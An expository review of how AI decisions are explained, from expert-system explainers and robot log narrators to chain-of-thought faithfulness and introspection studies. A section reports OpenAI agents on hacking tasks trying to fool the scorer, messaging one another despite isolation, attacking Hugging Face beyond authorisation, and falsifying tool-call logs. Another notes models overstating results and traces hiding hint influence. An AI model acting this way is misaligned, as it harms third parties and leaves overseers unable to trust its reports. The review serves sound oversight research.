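Kühn and Birk (1993) answer this objection in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*. A lathe shapes a piece of metal by rotating it against a cutting tool, and a production plan specifies the tool and speed for each cut. Their program, RIETO, explains such plans without any record of how the planner produced them. RIETO and the planner both use the same rules and background information, which researchers collected from textbooks, past cases and experts.

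If a user asks about the cutting speed, RIETO finds all the rules about cutting speed and keeps those that apply to the workpiece. It then looks for rules that agree with the rest of the plan and presents the most specific one. In a sample session, the user asks why a tool has an insert of size 15. RIETO cites a rule that recommends this size for cuts with a medium chip section (the cross-section of the strip of metal the tool removes). The user can then ask for the reason behind the rule and for its source, a textbook.

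Kühn and Birk concede that engineers checking the planner need a trace. But they argue that an ordinary user mainly wants to know whether the plan is good, and that an explainer based on a trace is always biased towards the planner's solution. RIETO can criticise the plan. For example, if the user suggests another speed and all the relevant rules favour it, RIETO reports that the suggestion is better. Kühn and Birk expect RIETO's judgement of a single detail to be sounder than the planner's, because the planner probably had to ignore some relevant knowledge to find a plan at all.

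This last argument is doubtful because the parts of a plan affect one another. A slightly worse tool may be the right choice for one cut if it saves changing tools before the next, and an explainer that considers one detail at a time could miss this. RIETO also can't help a user who wants to predict the planner's next decision, because that decision depends on the rules the planner actually applies.

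Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, set a stricter standard. They require an explanation to reflect both the system's knowledge and its reasoning, and the explainer to generate it from the knowledge the system uses to solve problems. They were criticizing text that programmers write in advance, which may no longer match the program after someone changes it. The separate knowledge in REX could presumably become outdated in the same way. RIETO avoids that problem by sharing its rules with the planner, but its explanations still don't reflect the planner's reasoning.

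In *Explaining reasoning*, Southwick (1991) proposes judging an explanation by whether it lets users act on a conclusion or refute it. Some explanations merely make users happy with the conclusion. RIETO does fairly well by this standard because it can argue against the plan. REX seems more likely to fail, since it starts from the system's conclusion and looks for a way to reach it. With enough knowledge, such an explainer could probably find support for a wrong conclusion.

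### Explaining while solving the problem

Barzilay and colleagues object instead that REX repeats much of the expert system's work. Their own program, the Security Assistant, recommends defences for computer systems. It has a second, simpler model of the subject, used only for explanation, which the expert system fills in as it reasons. For example, the expert system represents a defence by a relation with five parts, including where the defence is and where it works, while the explanation model only links the defence to the damage it prevents. The program can use a chain of such links to explain that a security measure blocks illegal logins, which might otherwise allow an intruder to modify a data file.

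This avoids a second round of reasoning, but the expert system must fill in the model for every case, even those nobody asks about. The overhead therefore occurs at the same time as with a log.

Researchers argued heatedly at workshops in 1988 and 1990 about whether explanation was as central to an expert system as problem solving, but by a 1993 workshop most participants agreed that it was. Wick wants to integrate the two tasks more closely, and suggests that a system could consult its explainer before reaching a conclusion. If the explainer could justify a hypothesis in several ways, the system would increase its confidence in that hypothesis. People describing a problem to a colleague often notice something they had missed, and a program might benefit similarly. For instance, it might discover an exception to a rule it had learned from experience when it tried to justify the rule.

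Such an explanation could be faithful even though the explainer had its own knowledge. If the van's explainer couldn't justify I-90 and this made the planner search longer, the explainer would have helped produce the final choice. But the planner would have to wait for the explainer before acting. Wick presents the idea as a future possibility and reports no experiment.

### Reasons learned from human players

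In 2018 and 2019, Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues developed rationale generation, a version of this approach in which the explainer learned from human commentary. People played Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river, and explained their moves aloud. A neural network learned to translate a situation and a move into the sort of comment a player would make. Another program then played the game, and the network supplied first-person reasons for that program's moves.

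The researchers asked people whether the comments sounded human, justified the moves adequately, were easy to understand and gave them confidence in the program. These questions measure whether people accept an explanation, not whether it accurately describes how the program made its decision. The network had no information about how the program chose its moves, so it would give the same reason for any two programs that made the same move in the same situation, even if one had searched for a safe path and the other had moved at random. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that the comments might not reflect the real decision process. They aimed to give non-experts quick, natural explanations.

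Large language models have since made this special training largely unnecessary, because they have already learned from text how people give reasons. Newer systems also give the model the robot's internal records, which the Frogger network lacked.

### Language models as narrators of logs

*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these systems. In one, a single language model receives all of a robot's logs and answers questions about them. Another, REFLECT, combines the robot's plan with camera images and sound into a summary of events, and checks whether each step achieved its goal. It then gives a language model different instructions depending on whether a step failed. RONAR draws on similar information to produce a running narration, which it can use to explain failures.

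A language model can handle questions in almost any wording, connect entries from different parts of a log and leave out technical details. This would remove most of the clutter that Swartout found in the digitalis adviser's explanations. It can also supply background knowledge that a log lacks.

The same abilities let a language model invent reasons. Suppose the van's log contains a report of a jam on the bridge and, a second later, the choice of I-90, but no comparison of the two routes. The model could easily write that the van chose I-90 because of the jam. Like REX, it would be reconstructing the reason, but it wouldn't have to build an explicit chain of causes that an engineer could check.

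### One explainer for each component

A robot usually consists of several programs, and the reason for what it does may lie in any of them. *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2024) proposes that each component should have its own log and explainer, because a planner and an image classifier need different kinds of explanation. The user would put all questions to a single interface, which would pass each one to the right explainer.

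Winikoff imagines a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. An investigator asks why it didn't stop and is told that another car was close behind and no alternative manoeuvre was possible. The investigator then asks about alternative manoeuvres and eventually learns that the self-driving car had prioritised avoiding other vehicles because its image-processing component hadn't recognised the pedestrian, who was carrying packages, as a human. No single component could have explained the whole accident, so each answer has to name any other component it depends on so that the interface can send the next question there.

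Sending the initial question to the right explainer is also difficult. The car could label every action with the component that chose it, but this doesn't work well for questions about actions the car didn't take. In another of Winikoff's examples, the sensing component decides against stopping, a set of driving rules excludes a lane change, and a planner decides that slowing down and hitting the obstacle is the least bad option. The interface could send "why didn't you stop?" to every explainer, but it would then have to combine their answers or choose among them.

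HEXAR puts a simpler version of this idea into practice. Love and colleagues used a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, as a home assistant. A task planner turned each request into a sequence of skills, and each component had an explainer of a different kind:

| Component | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan, any errors in it and the status of each skill |
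| Navigation | A language model reads filtered logs, along with examples of possible problems |
| Asking people for help | A model of cause and effect finds a change that would have led to success |
| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that the robot ran out of time to finish speaking |
| Pizza recommendations | A method called LIME finds the ingredient that influenced the choice most |

When a user asks a question, HEXAR's selector checks the robot's latest plan. If the plan is invalid or a skill has failed, the selector chooses the explainer for the affected component. Otherwise, a language model chooses the explainer that best fits the question. HEXAR reads information that the robot's components already produce, so engineers don't have to modify the planner.

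### How well HEXAR worked

Love and colleagues recorded the robot in 20 situations, such as meeting an obstacle or finding nobody to help. They used three versions of the task and three questions for each situation, which gave 180 cases. They compared HEXAR with two other systems. In one, a single language model received all the same information. In the other, every explainer answered every question, and a language model combined the answers. Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which system had produced them.

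| | HEXAR | Single language model | All explainers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the main cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included something false | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Gave the cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time to answer | 1.7 seconds | 7.9 seconds | 10.1 seconds |

The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases. In the other case, the plan left out a trip to the living room, where the robot was supposed to deliver a book. When someone asked why the robot hadn't gone there, the selector passed the question to the navigation explainer, and the robot replied that it didn't have enough information.

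HEXAR's lead is large, but the statistical tests probably overstate the evidence for it, because they treat the 180 cases as independent even though each situation accounts for nine of them. The language model was Phi-4, which is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so a stronger model might have made fewer mistakes in any of the three arrangements.

The combined version shows how an explainer can invent reasons. In one situation, the robot couldn't fetch coffee because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only this reason. The combined version gave it too, but incorrectly added that the robot's plan was wrong because it didn't include going to the kitchen first. Love and colleagues found that the planner's explainer often reported faults that didn't exist, and that these ended up in the combined version's answers.

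HEXAR uses the same explainer for the planner, but avoids most of these inventions by not consulting it when the problem lies elsewhere. The explainer's tendency to invent faults remains, and could cause trouble if a user questioned a sound plan. None of the 20 situations tested this, because in all four that involved planning, either the plan was faulty or the robot couldn't do what the user wanted.

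The van's customer is questioning a sound plan. Nothing has failed, so HEXAR's selector would have to tell from the wording that the question was about planning. The planner's explainer would then receive the request, the plan and the status of each step. It would have no record of Route 520, so it could give only a plausible reason for preferring I-90.

Even correct answers about the faulty plans don't show how the planner made its choices. Love and colleagues wrote those plans themselves so that the faults would occur reliably. An explainer could correctly report that a plan left out a step, but it couldn't find the planner's reason for the omission, because the planner hadn't written the plan.

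The time taken to answer is only part of the overhead. The explainers worked from recordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would slow down a robot while it works.

### Comparing systems with a scoresheet

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) offers a way to compare such different systems. The scoresheet records which types of question a system can answer, what concepts its answers use and whether it produces them automatically. It also records whether the answers' veracity, or faithfulness, is low or high, and what the developers did to ensure it.

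Winikoff and colleagues have high confidence in explanations that come directly from the component that made the decision or from a log of what it did. If an explanation comes from a separate model, they want evidence that this model matches the real one. They applied the form to six systems:

| System | Basis for explaining a particular decision | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, recommending activities in a city | Whatever the model writes when asked | Users can't rely on it |
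| A generator of medical images | None, apart from a confidence level | Not applicable |
| A planner for a service robot | A log of what it did and why | High, but developers must compose the answers by hand |
| A BDI program for search-and-rescue drones | Logs | High, and the answers are automatic |
| A group of agents trained by trial and error | The agents' own decision rules | High, but answers describe likely behaviour, not a particular run |
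| A taxi scheduler that combines planning and learning | The planner's records, and nothing for the component that learns low-level actions | High for the planner only |

ChatGPT answered a wider range of questions than Winikoff and colleagues had expected, but they found no information about any steps taken to make its explanations match its actual reasons. The service robot's log could also support answers to many kinds of question, but somebody had to write those answers. If a language model wrote them, the form's high rating for answers from logs would be too generous. In the HEXAR experiment, the single language model worked from logs and other records of what the robot did, and 28% of its answers still included something false.

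Only Winikoff and colleagues had used the form when they published it, so it's unclear whether other people would give the same ratings. Winikoff and colleagues also suggest testing veracity by experiment. An engineer would look for two situations in which the system behaves differently, even though its explanation mentions only features they share. That explanation must have left out whatever caused the difference.

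A similar test would work for a language model that narrates a log. An engineer could delete the entry comparing Route 520 with I-90, and anything else in the log that would let the model infer the travel times, then ask again why the van took I-90. If the model still answered that Route 520 would have been slower, it would be giving a reason that was no longer in the log.

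## Is the reasoning a language-model agent writes down a record of its decision?

Suppose that a language model, not a search program, chooses the delivery van's route. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness, the software around the model, runs it in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing. One trip across the lake might go like this:

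1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the delivery address and a list of tools.
2. The model writes that it needs current travel times and requests them from a traffic service.
3. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text: 40 minutes by Route 520, 25 by I-90.
4. The model processes the longer text, writes that I-90 is 15 minutes quicker, and requests a route over I-90.
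5. The harness passes the route to the van's controls and reports the outcome, and the loop continues until the parcel arrives.

This produces two records. The harness log holds the inputs, tool requests and results, and the reasoning trace holds what the model wrote in between. Every request has to go through the harness, so the log is complete for what it covers unless someone tampers with it. The log proves that the model had both travel times before it chose I-90, but not that it compared them. A comparison appears only in the trace, which the model wrote itself.

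Checking the harness log can still expose a false explanation. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answered 89% of one set of data tasks and 94% of another without using a tool. If an agent answered this way but said it had looked something up, the log would show no tool call.

### A log that the agent reads

A language model reads its earlier text as it writes more, so deleting its trace halfway through can change what it does, whereas deleting a GOAL agent's log would not affect the agent's next decision. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why this matters for the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose each token, it passes information through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can reach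 an earlier one only if the model writes it down as a token, which then enters at the first layer like any other text.

This limits how many steps can build on one another inside the network. Comparing 40 with 25 takes very few steps. But suppose the van has twelve parcels, and the customers are at home at different times. The model has to try an order, find that the ninth customer will be out, move that stop and recalculate the rest. It will probably write down partial schedules and work from them, much as a person would on paper. Korbak and colleagues call this use of the trace working memory. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar description by Levy and colleagues, who regard the trace as an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to a reader.

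The trace is then partly the planning itself, unlike the logs and reconstructed accounts in the earlier sections. It may still not fully explain the decision, because it can leave out a consideration that settled the matter or include reasoning written after the agent had already decided. Researchers have developed tests for both problems.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the usual test for omitted reasons in 2023. In the van's case, a tester might see the model choose Route 520 on a quiet morning, then add a note that the dispatcher favours I-90 and ask again. If the model switches to I-90 and its trace mentions only the risk of an accident on the bridge, the note probably caused the switch, and the trace is plausible but not faithful.

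Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues swayed models on a range of reasoning tasks with hints, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, and that the models' traces did not mention these hints. Those models wrote out their reasoning because a prompt told them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long traces before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these with six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model disclosed what influenced its answer. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

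Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The traces acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The dispatcher's note would be a sycophancy hint, which suggests an answer for the model to agree with. Hints of this kind had one of the lowest acknowledgment rates, at 53.9%.

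These percentages depend partly on the method used to decide what counts as a mention. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That difference is too small to explain the 50-point gap between the best and worst models, but large enough to make small differences between models meaningless.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint also seems to depend less on what the hint suggests than on whether it looks improper. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in a set of logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The first figure alone would make the reasoning traces look almost perfectly faithful.

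Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a customer who sees only the van's final message would miss reasons that an engineer could find in the trace.

### Cutting and editing the trace

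A different test shows whether a model's answer was fixed before it wrote the reasons. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut traces off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same however early the cut, the rest of the trace probably made no difference. The model was large for its time, and its traces averaged only four sentences. The last column below gives the share of shortened traces that led to a different answer, averaged over the cut points.

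| Type of question | Correct without a trace | Correct with a trace | Answer differs after a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic problems | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Completing a text | 71% | 66% | 12% |
| Harder school science | 88% | 90% | 5% |
| Easier school science | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The trace had almost no effect on the model's answers to easy science questions, but the model relied on it heavily for algebra. On the logic problems, the trace often changed the answer but hardly improved the score, which shows that a model can rely on a trace without benefiting much from it.

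Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. They changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning but left the question alone. The model continued from the wrong number instead of the one in the question, reached 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

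Two further tests checked whether the benefit came from something other than the meaning of the words. The gain in accuracy disappeared when rows of dots replaced the trace, so extra computing time alone didn't help. Rewording the trace left accuracy about the same, so the model was probably not encoding extra information in its wording.

*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents' plans and stated reasons for using tools may be justifications that don't determine what happens. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this with two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on a file-moving task. The task histories came in pairs, with a certain file locked in one and unlocked in the other. When the reasoning matched the history, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When the experimenters combined the locked history with reasoning written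 for the unlocked one, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs, the same number in which it had moved the unlocked file. Both models acted on the written reasoning even when the history contradicted it.

A trace can pass this test and still fail the hint test. If the dispatcher's note leads the van's model to write a one-sided case for I-90, and the model then acts on that case, editing the case will change the route. The trace produced the decision, but it doesn't show why the model wrote a one-sided case. An explanation taken from it would therefore be true but incomplete, because it would omit the dispatcher's influence.

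*Position* (2026), a paper on making models consistent with themselves, describes a test that comes closer to what the customer wants to know. The tester changes the factor identified as decisive in the trace and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the trace implies. This resembles Debrief's replays of the simulated pilot's decisions, except that the model's own explanation determines which feature to alter. If the model wrote that it chose I-90 because of the traffic, it should choose Route 520 once the traffic clears.

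An agent's conclusion can also fail to follow from its reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that language-model agents in multi-step strategic settings carried out the decisions they stated but often failed to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. The van's model might correctly list travel times of 40 and 25 minutes, write "so take Route 520", which is the slower route, and take it. An explainer that quoted the model's argument would then give reasons for the other route, even though the stated conclusion matched what the van did.

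Other tests examine individual steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether each step is necessary for the answer and whether it is sufficient. The method needs only the access that a paying customer has, so it could cover 16 leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. Like Young, it found that training predicted faithfulness better than size did. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compares the links stated in the text with the links the model uses. If step 5 begins "given the travel times in step 2", then knowing step 2 should make step 5 easier to predict, even when all the other earlier steps are known. The paper measures this with conditional mutual information, which is zero if step 2 adds nothing.

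### Does a hard task force the reasons into the text?

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might reason in text. The task may need more consecutive steps than the network can perform internally, or the model may have a tendency to write out its reasoning because of how its developers trained it, which can disappear. They argue that a transformer must use its trace as working memory when a task is hard enough, and that people can, by default, understand what it writes. An easy task may not require the trace, so there is no guarantee that the model uses it this way.

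The table above fits this argument, since the model depended on its trace most for the algebra problems that it could rarely solve without one. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, and that traces were less faithful for easier addition problems than for harder ones. A task that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one, which can then determine the answer before writing any reasons.

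More direct evidence comes from the model's internal state. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked there for signs of the final answer while the model was still writing. Early on, they found only a rough gist. In tasks that combine several steps, a clear signal of the answer appeared only at the end, so the model had apparently not worked out the whole solution before writing it down.

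The hint tests are weaker evidence against Korbak and colleagues than they seem, because a hint makes a hard question easy. A model can copy the suggested answer without any reasoning, so its written trace can contain anything. Korbak and colleagues point out that such tests mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model must write from what it tends to write. Low scores therefore show that traces are unreliable when a shortcut exists. They are much weaker evidence about the twelve-parcel schedule, where the model isn't given a suggested answer.

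*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how difficult a task can be before models need written reasoning. Gould, Ward and colleagues gave models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 more than 30,000 questions and prevented them from writing any reasoning first. GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Choosing between two bridges takes a person only a few seconds, so a current model could do it without writing anything, and its trace might have played no part in the choice even if every word were true. The twelve-parcel schedule would probably take a person longer than three minutes, but at the same rate of growth the time horizon would reach an hour in a little over four years.

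Korbak and colleagues argue that a hard task forces a model to write out some of its reasoning, but they concede that the parts that would reflect badly on the model may stay inside the network. Researchers are also developing models that take their own output back as input in the form of long series of numbers instead of words. These models could solve hard problems without leaving a readable trace.

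### What traces revealed about an attack by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Some tasks were impossible by the permitted route, and agents began looking for ways to fool the scoring program. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety group. They report what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

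Their two main records were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning traces. They could not replay decisions as UK AISI did with Mythos 5, because OpenAI had shut down the model behind about 95% of the agents. They had to rely on what the agents had written to find out why the agents had joined the attack.

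They selected 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the reasons in each transcript. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
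| To see what they might find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol judged that the scoring program was the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. An investigator who saw only a list of actions might well have concluded that most of the agents were just after the answers. In the traces, agents also acknowledged that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

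Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels closely. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody tested whether an agent would have stayed out of the attack without its stated reason. But the agents' behaviour supports the main finding. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help the others learn how scoring worked.

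Omissions from the traces are harder to interpret. A search of all the transcripts found only rare, weak signs of agents planning to deceive people, and between three and six agents that considered alerting anyone. Deciding to say nothing takes hardly any reasoning, so by Korbak and colleagues' argument an agent could do it without writing anything about the decision in its trace. The investigators also marked several passages of written reasoning that they weren't sure they understood.

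The incident also showed that a harness log can be wrong. The agents mistakenly expected the scoring program to check the record of their tool calls, and some found a way to falsify that record. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST", and the agent then exposed the false entry by remarking in its trace that the trick had worked. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train its models on what their traces contain. Every false entry that Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test, but the researchers couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

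Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had restarted. To estimate how much, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

### What a trace costs

A trace takes up little storage, but writing it takes time. At about four characters a token, 20,000 tokens come to 80 KB. A model that produces 100 tokens a second would need more than three minutes to write them, while the van's customer waited, and the van might have to pull over. The problems in *LongCoT*, a test of extended reasoning, require tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens each.

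Reading traces is expensive too. Many of the transcripts in the OpenAI investigation were millions of tokens long, and Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. The analysis filled more than a thousand pages.

Time spent writing a trace is overhead only if the model would have decided equally well without it. In the file experiment, Qwen3-8B often needed the trace. When a file's lock changed partway through the history and the model had to act without reasoning, it relied on the outdated information. It moved the newly locked file in 17 pairs and the newly unlocked one in only 4.

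*Same Context, Different Agents* measured the effect in larger models. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 answered without using a tool in 24% of the tasks in one set and 32% in the other. These shares fell to 8% and 7% at medium reasoning effort, and to 3% in both sets at high effort. Switching reasoning on also improved its results more than having several agents work together, at about the same cost. GPT-5.5 gained much less from additional reasoning. At high effort it still skipped the tools in 78% and 87% of tasks, and its accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points on one set and 0.2 on the other. Neither gain is distinguishable from chance.

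Longer traces may accompany worse answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote too much on seemingly simple tasks, and that correct traces tended to be shorter than incorrect ones. Hard questions probably cause both long traces and mistakes, so this doesn't prove that shortening a trace would improve the answer.

Some of the text seems to be wasted. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* mentions another 2026 test, in which corrupting a step had no effect after about 70% to 85% of the trace. If that held for the van, the last 3,000 to 6,000 of its 20,000 tokens would delay the customer by 30 to 60 seconds without affecting the route. An engineer could save that time by stopping the model early, but would need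 a way to tell, while the model was still writing, that the route would no longer change.

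## Can a language model report its reasons by introspection?

Suppose the customer asks the van's language model after the drive why it chose I-90. The model could compose a sensible answer from the travel times in its text or the reasoning it wrote before choosing, but so could anyone else with the same text. The model would be introspecting only if it drew on the internal states that led to the choice.

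A model's account of its own work can be wrong even when there is a record to check it against. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported that two models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one and overstated their results in their write-ups. Researchers can use the experimental results to correct such a write-up, but the harness has no record of how a network weighed one option against another, so they have had to find other ways to test what models report about their decisions.

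### Two conditions

Most of the experiments test for either privileged access or grounding. A model has privileged access if its report contains information that an equally capable outside observer couldn't get from the model's input and output. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) defines a grounded report as one that causally depends on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" may just be repeating its training data, in which case the report is accurate but not grounded.

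A report can meet one condition without the other. If traffic on Route 520 affects the van model's internal state, and that state leads the model to mention traffic, its report is grounded, but anyone who had read the traffic news could have given the same explanation. Training might also give the model a habit of choosing toll-free roads and, separately, a habit of describing itself as averse to tolls. That description would be true and might tell an observer something new, but it would not come from the habit that produced the choice.

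### Can an outsider do as well?

In one test, models that seemed to introspect did no better than an outside observer. Comsa and Shanahan had reported that a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that determines how randomly it picks each word, after writing a sentence. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues asked models for "factual" or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that models generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as well.

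Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found the same weakness in two experiments that seemed to test introspection more deeply, using activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. It did well, which seemed to show that it could read its own activations. Singh and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the numbers that represent the input words before the first layer processes them. The probe matched or beat the model. When they used an arbitrary grouping unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always guessing the more common label.

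The other experiment gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and asked them to predict how strongly their activations favoured the true or the false answer. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time, while a probe that received only the two names, "France" and "Rome" in this example, was right 50% to 57%. These results show that the tasks didn't require privileged access, though they don't prove that the models lack it.

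Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations on request. Aoki and colleagues ran a harder test of this ability. The model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns while receiving a score based on its activations, so the text did not reveal what the score measured. The models influenced the score in some settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

The best-known positive evidence for privileged access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as what the second letter of their answer to a certain prompt would be, or whether they would pick the option that made more money. The model had to answer without writing any reasoning. The experiment worked as follows:

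1. Record how Llama 70B responds to many prompts, and train it on the correct answers to questions about those responses.
2. Train GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about the trained Llama's behaviour.
3. Ask both models about Llama's responses to new kinds of prompt.

Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, although the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time, and giving it more examples of that behaviour didn't close the gap. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted it. Each model therefore seemed to have information about itself that the other lacked.

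In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from another model, without telling it about the change. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, so the predictions had partly followed the change.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own answers by simulation, working out inside the network what it would answer and then extracting the second letter. This resembles Debrief's replays of the simulated pilot's decisions, except that Debrief also altered the situation to find out what mattered. A model that only simulates its answer could tell the customer that it would take I-90 again, but not why. Simulation would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write.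 A twelve-parcel schedule would probably also be too long to simulate.

The models also had no advantage in predicting themselves on a task that matters more for explanations. Binder and colleagues trained them to predict whether they would change an answer when the user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

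Even where a model predicts itself better than another model does, introspection may not be the cause. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), which tested models' judgements about language, Song, Hu and Mahowald point out that differences in two models' training data and built-in tendencies could produce such an advantage by themselves. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau attribute the apparent advantage of asking a model about itself largely to how similar the models were to one another.

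### Training a copy to explain the original

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested privileged access on questions closer to "why?". In one task, they planted hints in multiple-choice questions, as in the tests of reasoning traces, and trained a copy of the model to predict what the original would have answered without the hint. In the van example, the copy would predict which road the model would have taken without the dispatcher's note.

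In another task, while the model completed a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", they replaced some of its activations with those from a sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right when the original model was Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
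|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model was bad at predicting the effect of hints, mainly because it almost always predicted that they made no difference. After training, it predicted the original model's behaviour much better than Llama did. This differs from the "Are you sure?" result, and van Duijn and colleagues reasonably describe the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

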